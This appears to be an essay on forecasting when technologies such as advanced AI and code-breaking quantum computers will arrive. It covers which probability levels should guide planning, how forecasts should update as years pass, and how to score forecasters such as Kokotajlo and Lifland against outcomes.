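The survey question is about "your own work," so its milestone depends on the respondent's job. AI that can automate all white-collar work could do 80 percent of a programmer's job but not of a roofer's. Reaching the AI Futures Project's milestone would therefore mean reaching the survey's for most Anthropic staff, who presumably work at desks, but not for US workers in general. Some of the gap between 5 percent and "over half" may come from differences between respondents' jobs rather than disagreement about AI.

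For desk jobs, then, the authors' estimates of 35–65 percent before 2028 are minimum estimates of the chance of reaching the survey's easier milestone by the end of 2030. An author at 65 percent would count as expecting it. An author at 35 percent would stay below 50 percent only if they thought the chance of reaching the milestone in each of the next three years, given that it hadn't been reached already, averaged less than 9 percent. That would be strange for someone who also thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. So all six authors would almost certainly agree with the majority of Anthropic staff.

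A forecast's condition could change whether its author expects the milestone by a given date. Suppose an author gives a 60 percent chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development, and a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond 2030. The author's overall probability is then 42 percent, which is below even odds. Staff who answered the survey may or may not have allowed for a slowdown.

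Converting in the other direction is even less informative. If just over half of the staff "expect" the milestone, their average probability that it will be reached by 2030 could be anything from about 25 to 75 percent. The authors' minimums of 35 to 65 percent fall within that range, so the two publications don't show that the staff and the authors disagree. Asking the staff for their probability that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows it down, would allow a direct comparison.

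## Which probability level matters for a decision?

A planner who has a forecaster's full probability curve must still pick one date to be ready by. The median is the best choice only if being too early is as bad as being too late.

Suppose that each year of being ready before the milestone arrives costs e, perhaps in staff and equipment with nothing to do yet, and each year of not being ready after it arrives costs l. A planner who intends to be ready by date d can ask what a short delay would change. If the milestone hasn't arrived by d, which has probability 1 − F(d), delay saves money at the rate e. If it has arrived, which has probability F(d), delay costs money at the rate l. Delay therefore pays as long as e × (1 − F(d)) is greater than l × F(d), and the best date is the one at which the two are equal:

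F(d) = e / (e + l).

The table applies this to the invented forecast from the first section, which gave 10 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2060.

| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Probability level | Date to be ready |
|---|---|---|
| 99 times as much | 1% | Mid-2027 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | End of 2030 |
| 4 times as much | 20% | Mid-2033 |
| The same | 50% | End of 2040 |
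| A quarter as much | 80% | After 2060, or no date |

In the last row, F may level off below 80 percent because the milestone may never arrive. The planner would then always do better to wait, and so should never prepare.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) traces the rule to work by Koenker and Bassett in 1978. Electricity grid operators face a similar problem when they decide how much reserve capacity to hold. The rule also works in reverse, so a government that plans for the median is treating being a year late as no worse than being a year early, even if it doesn't mean to.

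Planners rarely know the exact cost ratio, but a rough estimate is often enough. If lateness costs between 4 and 19 times as much as earliness, the relevant probability level is between 5 and 20 percent. In the invented forecast, the corresponding date falls between the end of 2028 and mid-2033, well before the median.

### When costs don't rise in a straight line

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) works out which loss functions make a percentile the best choice. A year of error can do more harm in one decade than in another, as long as the ratio of harm from being late to harm from being early stays the same. Someone who expects a year of error to do more harm in 2035 than in 2028 can therefore still use the percentile rule.

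It fails if the loss grows with the square of the error, so that being two years late is four times as bad as being one year late. The best date is then the mean if early and late errors of the same size are equally bad. Otherwise it is an "expectile", a kind of mean that gives one side more weight, as *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) notes. Neither is usable when "never" has a positive probability and counts as infinitely late.

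Other losses happen all at once. Suppose a bank that isn't ready when the milestone arrives loses a fixed amount L, however late it is. Delaying by a year saves e, the cost of one year of early readiness, but adds a risk of losing L, so delay is worthwhile only while the yearly hazard is below e/L. If L equals the cost of 25 years of early readiness, the limit is 4 percent a year. In the invented forecast, the hazard passes 4 percent at the start of 2031, so the bank should be ready by then. The bank should ask the forecaster for yearly hazards, because a percentile doesn't show when the hazard passes the limit.

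A probability of never causes a further problem. If readiness costs e every year forever, its expected cost is infinite, and the planner can't judge whether it is worth having at all. The cost needs a cap. Suppose early readiness stops costing anything after n years, perhaps because the equipment is then paid off. Delay no longer saves money if the milestone comes more than n years after d, or never, because the planner pays for n years either way. The best date then satisfies

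F(d) = F(d + n) × e / (e + l).

If being late is nine times as costly as being early, a 30-year cap lowers the level in the invented forecast from 10 to about 7 percent and moves the date from the end of 2030 to late 2029. The cap also limits the planner's bill to n × e, which the planner can compare with the expected loss from never preparing.

### Replacing encryption in time

Much of the encryption that protects internet traffic would fail against a large enough quantum computer. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) addresses how soon organisations need to replace it. In *Mosca's inequality*, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years it takes to move to new encryption, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the current encryption. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data could be decrypted while it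 still needs to be secret.

The x is there because an attacker can copy encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Data sent just before the switch, y years from now, must stay secret for x years after that. If the machine arrives less than x + y years from now, the attacker can read that data while it still needs to be secret.

Since z is uncertain, the probability that the organisation has a problem is F(x + y). Each extra year of migration exposes roughly one more year of traffic, so the harm from finishing late grows at a nearly constant rate and the percentile rule fits fairly well.

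In the latest survey by Mosca and Piani, the median is 10 to 15 years away. Fitting constant and steadily rising hazards to the survey's 10-year figures puts the 10th percentile between about 1.5 and 6 years away. The example below uses 5 years for the 10th percentile and 12 for the median, and assumes migration takes 4 years.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Latest start, planning for the 10th percentile | Latest start, planning for the median |
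|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | Almost no time | In 1 year | In 8 years |
| Product plans | 5 years | 4 years ago | In 3 years |
| Medical records | 20 years | 19 years ago | 12 years ago |

The choice of percentile matters most for the product plans, because it determines whether the organisation is already late. At either percentile, the advice for medical records is to start now and move the most sensitive data first.

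Secret research could shorten these times. According to Ivezic, most of the 22 experts who commented on such research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. Losing two years would remove 40% of the time before a 10th percentile that is five years away, but only about 17% of the time before a median that is 12 years away.

Governments have set their own deadlines for protecting systems from quantum computers. Kelley (2026), in *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*, reports on executive orders intended partly to protect existing infrastructure. The orders set deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for high-value and high-impact federal systems, according to *Quantum Threat to Encryption is Now a Federal Procurement Issue*, a press release from the vendor Qtonic Quantum. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, describes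 later advice to protect the most sensitive systems first. Canada wants its high-priority federal systems protected by the end of 2031, and the European Union wants critical infrastructure protected by the end of 2030.

The example's 10th percentile, counted from the end of 2025, falls at the end of 2030, and its median falls at the end of 2037. If the machine arrives at the 10th percentile, an organisation that finishes by the end of 2030 would be just in time, but only for data that needs no lasting secrecy. If it arrives at the median, data sent just before the deadline stays safe for seven years. The medical records are exposed in both cases. The official deadlines are therefore cautious for things like login codes but late for long-lived secrets. Officials have to choose dates that agencies can meet, so the match with the 10th percentile may be a coincidence.

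Ivezic thinks it doesn't matter in practice whether the 10-year probability is 28 or 49 percent, because no security chief would wait if a firewall had even a 28 percent chance of becoming useless by 2036. Under the cost rule, this is right if being late costs more than about 2.6 times as much as being early. The best date for a live system is then within ten years at either probability. If being late and being early cost the same, the best date is more than ten years away at either probability.

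### The burden of proof for 10 percent

A planner whose possible losses justify using the 10th percentile still has to decide whether to believe the forecaster's 10 percent. Karnofsky gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. He expected many readers to find this too wild, and asked how good the evidence would have to be for them to accept it. He thinks such reactions usually rest on a simple comparison that makes the claim look very unlikely. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain how it differs from all the startups that weren't. Karnofsky goes through several such comparisons for AI.

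| Reason for doubt | Karnofsky's reply |
|---|---|
| Most centuries can't be the most important one, so the chance for this one is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, or far lower if humanity lasts billions of years | If humanity lasts that long, people alive now are among the earliest, which makes the chance about 1 in 1,000 |
| People have been trying to build such AI for decades without success | A few decades is a short time, and Davidson's model, which uses little else, still gives 8 percent by 2036 |
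| The world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for two centuries | Growth accelerated over the longer run of history, and extending that trend gives explosive growth by 2043–2065 |
| Experts have overhyped AI before | The hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and few experts after that treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility |

The starting probability largely determines how much evidence the claim needs. Karnofsky gives a 15–30 percent chance that this is the most important century in some sense. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to 15 percent requires evidence about 180 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio only has to be 1.3 to move from Davidson's 8 percent to 10 percent. Davidson's figure is the better starting point for a forecast of AI by 2036 because it concerns nearly the same event, while the claim about the most important century also depends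 on much that would have to happen after the AI arrived.

His reply about economic growth is the weakest. He acknowledges an open debate over whether growth accelerated steadily or went through a few eras with different growth rates. Even if the trend is real, it points to dates after 2036.

Other sceptics would wait until a mature field of experts agrees. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, answers that there isn't time. If greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and nobody had yet founded climate science, he says, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for the field to form. He also argues that people find the flaws in a claim sooner if others take it seriously, and that someone who always waits for consensus will never be early to an important problem.

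These are good reasons not to ignore a 10 percent forecast, but they don't show how much to spend on precautions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the AI arrives by 2036. At 10 percent it is worthwhile if L is more than 10 times C, and at 1 percent if L is more than 100 times C. A precaution that is cheap relative to the loss can therefore be worthwhile even if the forecast is much too high. Someone asked to pay for a precaution should work out the lowest probability at which it is worthwhile. If that is 1 percent, there is little need to settle whether 10 percent is right.

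### Hedging against early arrival

Ord's essay for Forethought recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to *hedge* against early arrival, because the world will be least prepared then. He uses "hedge" to mean giving early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He doesn't think they can wait for better forecasts, since he expects the uncertainty to last until the technology arrives.

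For a planner who would act on a probability as low as 10%, forecasters may disagree less than their medians suggest. Ord's median is about seven years later than Kokotajlo's, but Ord's 10th percentile is only about two years later. The comparison is rough because the two forecasts are for different milestones.

Ord gives different advice to people who already work on making AI go well. He thinks they hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. He thinks they probably undervalue projects that take five years or more to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

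This calculation uses F at the date when the project pays off, not the median. On Ord's figures, a five-year project beats a quick alternative if it would be at least 1.25 times as valuable when finished in time. On Kokotajlo's, the chance of arrival within five years is about 50 percent, so the project has to be about twice as valuable. Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so many long projects would meet either threshold. He assumes that work finished too late is worth nothing, which undervalues some projects. But he also notes that safety work may be worth more now, while few people do it, which favors quicker projects.

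One reader replied that Ord is right about the uncertainty but that most people should still concentrate on AI arriving early. This reader thinks work aimed at early arrival has more effect because few people are doing it yet, the world will have changed less by then, and an early arrival is more dangerous. The reader also expects such work to remain useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival would help less if AI comes early.

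Whether to favour early work depends on the size of these advantages. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving early, meaning within five years, as Ord thinks. To be the better choice, work that helps only if AI arrives early must then be four times as effective in that case as other work is if AI arrives late. If the early work also has half the other work's value when AI arrives late, being twice as effective is enough. The reader gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and at that probability any advantage favours early work. Much of the disagreement with Ord is therefore about the probability, and the rest is about how useful the early work would be if AI arrived late.

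Work on early arrival may do more harm than the reader claimed if AI comes late. Another reader objected that companies such as Anthropic seem to use the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward. A third thought that too few people were trying to delay AI, which would be the most direct hedge. The cost rule can't represent delay because it treats the curve F as fixed, and a government that slows development changes F.

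People choosing a project should ask forecasters how likely the technology is to arrive by the date the project would produce its benefits. People deciding what a whole community should do also need to know what others are already working on, since the first few people on a neglected problem usually add more than the next few hundred.

### Planning without an arrival date

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet.

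If they are right, the date when a capability arrives is a poor guide to when its effects will follow. In medicine, one of their examples, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A health service that wants to know when new treatments will reach patients has to add the length of the trials to the arrival date. If that delay could be from 5 to 20 years, a more precise arrival date hardly helps. Kapoor and colleagues would also ask whether the trials could be made faster, which may be a better use of the health service's time than another forecast.

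The objection is strong for effects that depend on wide adoption and weaker for harms that don't. One quantum computer would be enough to read stored traffic, even if nobody else changed how they work. Organisations that are slow to replace their encryption have to start sooner, so the arrival date matters more to them. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient, partly because they expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available. Institutions will need time to build that resilience too.

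Planners can instead base decisions on measurable signs of progress. Kapoor and colleagues intend to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, partly as an early warning. Ivezic would track nine technical capabilities of quantum computers instead of relying on an annual survey of opinion. This works if the sign appears early enough. An organisation that needs four years to prepare and gets two years' warning will be two years late. Planners should therefore ask how long the capability will take to have the effect they care about, and how much warning they can expect.

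### Thresholds chosen for effect

People can choose which probability level to report based on how it sounds. Someone with the invented forecast could say that the technology may arrive by 2030, which has a 10 percent chance, or that it may well not arrive before 2060, which has a 30 percent chance. Both statements are true, but listeners would prepare very differently depending on which one they heard.

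Quoting the top of a range can have the same effect as using a low threshold. The headline of Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* uses the top of the quantum survey's range of 28 to 49 percent, though the article's first paragraph gives the full range. The headline also changes the milestone, because the survey asked only about RSA-2048, while cryptocurrencies rely on elliptic-curve encryption. Ivezic says elliptic-curve encryption takes far fewer quantum resources to break, so the right figure for Bitcoin could be higher.

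Under the cost rule, waiting until arrival is 90 percent likely makes sense only if acting too early is nine times as bad as acting too late. Such a high threshold can still sound responsible, as when an official says that experts aren't yet confident the technology will arrive before some date. Ord compares such officials to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also find it credible that it won't.

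Some people use an extreme threshold for reasons other than persuasion. A low one is appropriate when preparing too late would do serious harm, which is how Karnofsky uses 10 percent. Other forecasters may choose an extreme threshold without realising it. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that people asked for their "best prediction" may give a percentile that reflects how bad they think each kind of error would be. If a cautious forecaster has given an early date for this reason, a planner who mistakes it for a median and moves it earlier will count the same caution twice.

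Someone who is given only the date for a low probability level should also ask for the median date, the probability that the technology never arrives, and the downside of the proposed action if it doesn't. Someone who is given only the date for a high probability level should ask for the 10th percentile date and how long preparation would take.

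## How should a forecast change, and be judged, as years pass?

A forecast has to change even when nothing happens. Suppose the milestone hasn't arrived by time t and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The probability on dates up to t is gone, so the forecaster scales up the rest until it adds up to 1 again. The chance of arrival by a later date s becomes

F(s given no arrival by t) = (F(s) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

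The table applies this to the invented forecast from the first section, and assumes that 20 of the last 30 points were on "never".

| | Stated at the end of 2026 | If nothing arrives by 2030 | If nothing arrives by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by 2040 | 50% | 44% | – |
| Arrival by 2060 | 70% | 67% | 40% |
| Never | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | After 2060 |

The new median is the date at which the old curve is halfway between F(t) and 1. If 2030 passes without arrival, the halfway point is 55 percent. The old curve reaches 55 percent in 2045, assuming straight lines between the stated points. Over four years without arrival, the median moves five years later, from 14 years away at the end of 2026 to 15 years away at the end of 2030.

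How quickly the median date moves later depends on the hazard. The four curves that give a 10 percent chance of arrival within 20 years behave very differently if the technology hasn't arrived by then.

| Shape | Median at the start | Median after 20 years without arrival | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly rising hazard | Year 51 | Year 55 | 35 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | Year 72 | Year 82 | 62 |
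| Constant hazard | Year 132 | Year 152 | 132 |
| Laplace-type | Year 180 | Year 220 | 200 |

To be consistent, a forecaster who assumes a constant hazard should keep saying the technology is the same number of years away, though people often mock forecasters for this. With a Laplace-type curve, the median arrival date moves two years later for every year that passes without the technology arriving.

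### Which numbers can drift

A forecaster shouldn't expect the probability of arrival by a *fixed date* to rise or fall on average, because today's figure should already be the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their likelihood. In the example, the milestone has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, which would raise the probability for 2040 to 100 percent, and a 90 percent chance of not arriving by then, which would lower it to 44.4 percent. The average is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 44.4, or 50 percent, which is where the forecaster started.

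As years pass without the technology arriving, this forecaster's probability of arrival by 2040 will fall slowly. This decline is reasonable because the small falls balance the chance that the technology arrives and the probability jumps to 100 percent.

Unlike the probability of arrival by a fixed date, the median arrival date can be expected to drift. For example, a forecaster's median might be 2040 today. If the milestone arrives by 2030, its date will be around 2028 on average, and otherwise the median will move to 2045. Weighted by probability, those outcomes average about 2043, so the forecaster expects to give a later date in future than the one given today. The mean arrival date, where it exists, shouldn't drift in this way.

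The total movement of a fixed-date probability should also be limited. If a forecaster starts at p, the squares of all later changes until the question is settled should add up to p(1 − p) on average, or 0.25 when starting from 50 percent. A forecaster who goes from 50 to 90 percent, back to 50 and up to 90 again has already reached 0.48, and someone who often does this is overreacting to news. Many small moves in the same direction suggest that a forecaster takes in each piece of news too slowly.

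### Two people's medians since 2018

Kokotajlo and Lifland are among the few forecasters whose records are long enough to check, and the AI Futures Project has collected those records. The last row of the table applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in April 2026.

| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | – |
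| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

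The milestone varies between rows. Kokotajlo's first two entries concern machines that match human intelligence, and the third concerns a "point of no return". A November 2023 statement that also gave 2027 was about automating 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Lifland's 2021 entry is for transformative AI. Both 2026 rows are for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

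Kokotajlo may have revised the forecast between the end of 2022 and January 2025, even though its median stayed at 2027. Two years without arrival would by themselves have moved the median two years later under a constant hazard, and about five months later under a linearly rising one. To keep it at 2027, Kokotajlo must have either seen the news from those years as evidence for an earlier arrival or expected a steeply rising hazard all along. Kokotajlo gave the argument behind Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmark model as the main reason for moving the median to 2028.

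Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been 1 in 16, and time passing without the forecast event should have pushed the median later. So Lifland may have been updating too slowly. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two AI benchmarks. He attributes part of a later revision to spending time around people who expected AI sooner, which is weaker evidence than a benchmark result.

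The probability for a fixed date is a fairer test. Lifland's probability of arrival by 2036 was more than 10 percent in 2021, about 20 percent in July 2022, under 50 percent in January 2024 and more than 50 percent from mid-2024 on. A 20 percent forecast has up to a 40 percent chance of later reaching 50 percent, so this rise doesn't show that the 2022 figure was unreasonable. The trend also didn't last, since both medians moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

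### The revision of November 2026

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published new distributions for an automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, would arrive before 2029. The group was slightly more confident than before because three ways of estimating the automated coder's date had given similar answers. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought the superhuman AI researcher would "likely" arrive in 2027.

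Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which is roughly 2 to the power 0.8. They estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

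Their own model had given this a low probability. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. That doesn't mean the model has less than a 4 percent chance of being right, because the size of the update depends on what else might be true. Suppose someone had given the model a 90 percent chance of being right and an alternative the other 10 percent, and the alternative gave so large a speed-up a 40 percent chance. After the new estimate, they would consider the two about equally likely to be right.

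One way to update the model is to keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave the February 2027 median mentioned earlier. This is risky when fewer than 1 in 25 futures match, because the result then depends on the model's most extreme runs, which are of little use if the model was more basically wrong. The group looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The 1.7 estimate is also uncertain and, if the model was any good, more likely to be too high than too low because it is so far out in the model's tail. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, made the filtered dates later because it implied slower growth between May and November.

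Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in several ways. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) agrees that the acceleration is dramatic and points out that, if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

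Lifland's August figures imply about an 18 percent chance of an automated coder by the end of 2027, on a straight line between his 10th percentile and his median. His probability for the superhuman researcher should have been no higher. Raising it from 18 to 55 percent, the lowest figure that counts as "likely" on the US intelligence scale, would take new evidence that is more than five times as probable if the researcher arrives in 2027 as it is otherwise.

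Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people should have made much of this update months earlier, because AI companies had already described how fast they were moving, and asks what anyone had expected METR to find. This complaint is an application of the rule about predictable drift. Suppose a forecaster would go to 60 percent if METR confirmed the companies' accounts and to 20 percent if it didn't. Staying at 25 percent beforehand makes sense only if the forecaster gives confirmation a 1 in 8 chance.

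The complaint is only partly fair to this group. In August, Lifland and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said AI had made their coding about four times as fast. Kokotajlo lowered this to two times, mainly because staff may exaggerate and an earlier METR study had found much smaller effects. A forecaster should have moved the forecast partway before an outside assessment arrived, even though the assessment was worth waiting for. Mowshowitz also thinks the group has now moved slightly too far, and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

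### What one outcome shows

Suppose forecaster A gives a milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and forecaster B gives it 10 percent. If it arrives by then, a neutral observer should multiply the odds that A is the better guide by 5, because A gave that outcome five times the probability B did. If it doesn't, the observer should multiply those odds by 5/9, because A gave that outcome 50 percent and B gave it 90 percent. An observer who initially trusted both equally would end up with an 83 percent probability that A is the better guide if the milestone arrives, or a 64 percent probability that B is if it doesn't.

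Arrival is more informative because B gave it a lower probability than A gave non-arrival. Neither outcome settles whether A or B is right, and declaring A refuted on 1 January 2031 treats a factor of 5/9 as if it were zero.

If further outcomes are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. If A gave 50 percent and B gave 10 percent to each of ten milestones and three arrived, the combined ratio is 5³ × (5/9)⁷, or about 2 in A's favour. Both forecasters did about equally badly, because 30 percent lies between their figures. If one of them had been right, five or six milestones would typically have been enough to favour that person by ten to one. Separating 10 percent from 12 percent to the same standard would take more than a thousand milestones.

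Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought should bet openly on results they disagree about. In their example, sceptics give a 10 percent chance to a particular finding about how well experts forecast more than 25 years ahead, and their opponents give it 50 percent. Before anyone sees the data, each side states how far each possible result would change its mind, which makes an unfavourable result harder to explain away.

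### Scoring rules

The *Brier score* is the squared error from the earlier discussion of precision. For a stated probability f, the *logarithmic score* is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Both are *proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

| Score | A (50%), arrival | B (10%), arrival | A (50%), no arrival | B (10%), no arrival |
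|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

After arrival, the two logarithmic scores differ by 1.61, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio of 5, so adding logarithmic scores is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on extreme forecasts. A forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happened gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score when the aim is to avoid dismissing catastrophes.

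A forecast of an arrival date contains many probabilities. The *ranked probability score* adds up their squared errors at several dates. The error at each date is the difference between F and the outcome, which is 1 if the milestone has arrived by then and 0 if it hasn't. If the invented forecaster's milestone arrives in 2035, the errors at 2030, 2040 and 2060 are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.30, and the score is 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.35.

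The ranked probability score gives credit for being close. Suppose two forecasters each put 10 percent on 2031–2040, but one puts the other 90 percent on 2041–2060 and the other puts it after 2060. If the milestone arrives in 2035, both get a logarithmic score of 2.30 for the period in which it arrived. Their ranked probability scores are 0.81 and 1.62, where lower is better, so the forecaster who expected the earlier date does better.

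The *continuous ranked probability score* integrates the squared error over time, so it covers every moment instead of a few chosen dates. It needs a final date whenever a forecaster assigns some probability to "never". Otherwise, the cumulative probability F stays below 1 forever, and the error adds up without limit if the milestone arrives.

### Milestones that haven't arrived

A technology given a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040 could arrive in 2029, but nobody can confirm that it missed the deadline until the end of 2040. Statisticians call a case *censored* while it is still unresolved. Leaving out censored cases makes forecasters seem to have expected technologies too late, because the only cases left are technologies that arrived before their deadlines.

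Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten technologies a 50 percent chance of arriving within ten years, with a constant hazard. About three should arrive in the first five years, with an average wait of a little over two years. A critic who compared only those three with the ten-year median would conclude that the forecaster had overestimated the wait fourfold, even though the arrivals matched the forecast.

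A forecast can be scored now on the probabilities it gave for dates up to the present. Each technology that hasn't arrived contributes −ln(1 − F(t)) to the logarithmic score, where F(t) is the forecast probability of arrival by the present date t. Each one that has arrived contributes the negative logarithm of the forecast density at its arrival date. The ranked probability score can also be limited to dates that have passed. Later parts of the curve can't be scored yet, so when a forecast's 10th percentile date has passed, we still know little about the accuracy of its 90th.

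People often judge an unfinished forecast against their latest opinion. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while one of his models gave December 2028. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate, and counted this in favour of adjusting models towards later dates. The November revision presumably makes December 2028 look better, although no superhuman coder had arrived between the two assessments to show which date was more accurate.

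### Forecasts scored after decades

The best long-range evidence is the study in which Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they did the same for 40 possible border changes. The scores below are averages over the three periods.

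| Subject | Changes within 25 years | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Score for always stating the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 12% of cases | 0.034 | 0.057 | About 0.08 |
| Borders | 23% of cases | 0.097 | 0.092 | About 0.13 |

The last column is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1997 knew how often change would occur. Both groups beat it on both subjects. When the specialists on nuclear weapons put a case above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the others, so their better scores didn't come from raising constant alarms. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that decision-makers should have preferred these specialists whatever probability they had chosen as their threshold for acting, but that the same wasn't true for borders.

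Errors grew as the forecast period lengthened, about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Many forecasters also raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. If the hazard is constant, a 20 percent chance in five years implies 36 percent in ten and 67 percent in 25. Most people who started at 10 percent or more gave later figures below those a constant hazard implies.

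The study is small, and participants spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 points and had to round anything below 5 percent down to zero, so 65 percent of the answers were zero. The authors also chose subjects on which they thought forecasters had a reasonable chance of success.

We observe only one outcome per question, which hides how forecasters would have scored under another. In the study, the specialists in 1997 gave nuclear war a 5 percent chance within ten years, and the others gave it 13 percent. No war came, and the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Even with a true risk of 5 percent a year, there would have been a 28 percent chance of 25 years without nuclear war, so that outcome is only 3.6 times as probable if there was no risk at all.

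Older technology forecasts might have supplied more cases, but Muehlhauser found them hard to use even when they had dates. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate "reliable" meant. Another from that year was that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet makes this true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Even a clear forecast can be impossible to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the available sources didn't give figures for that exact year.

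Muehlhauser also found few comparisons with a simple method such as extending a trend, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy. The people who ran even the best-known forecasting exercises seem never to have checked the results, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. These problems leave the accuracy of long-range technology forecasts mostly unknown, but they don't show that it is poor.

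### Forecasts of AI since 2024

AI forecasts over one or two years are easier to score. In October 2026, Todd compared about 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

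The table includes some of Todd's cases and two from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
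| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark | AI 2027: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Survey of forecasters: 88% by the end of 2025 | 81% |

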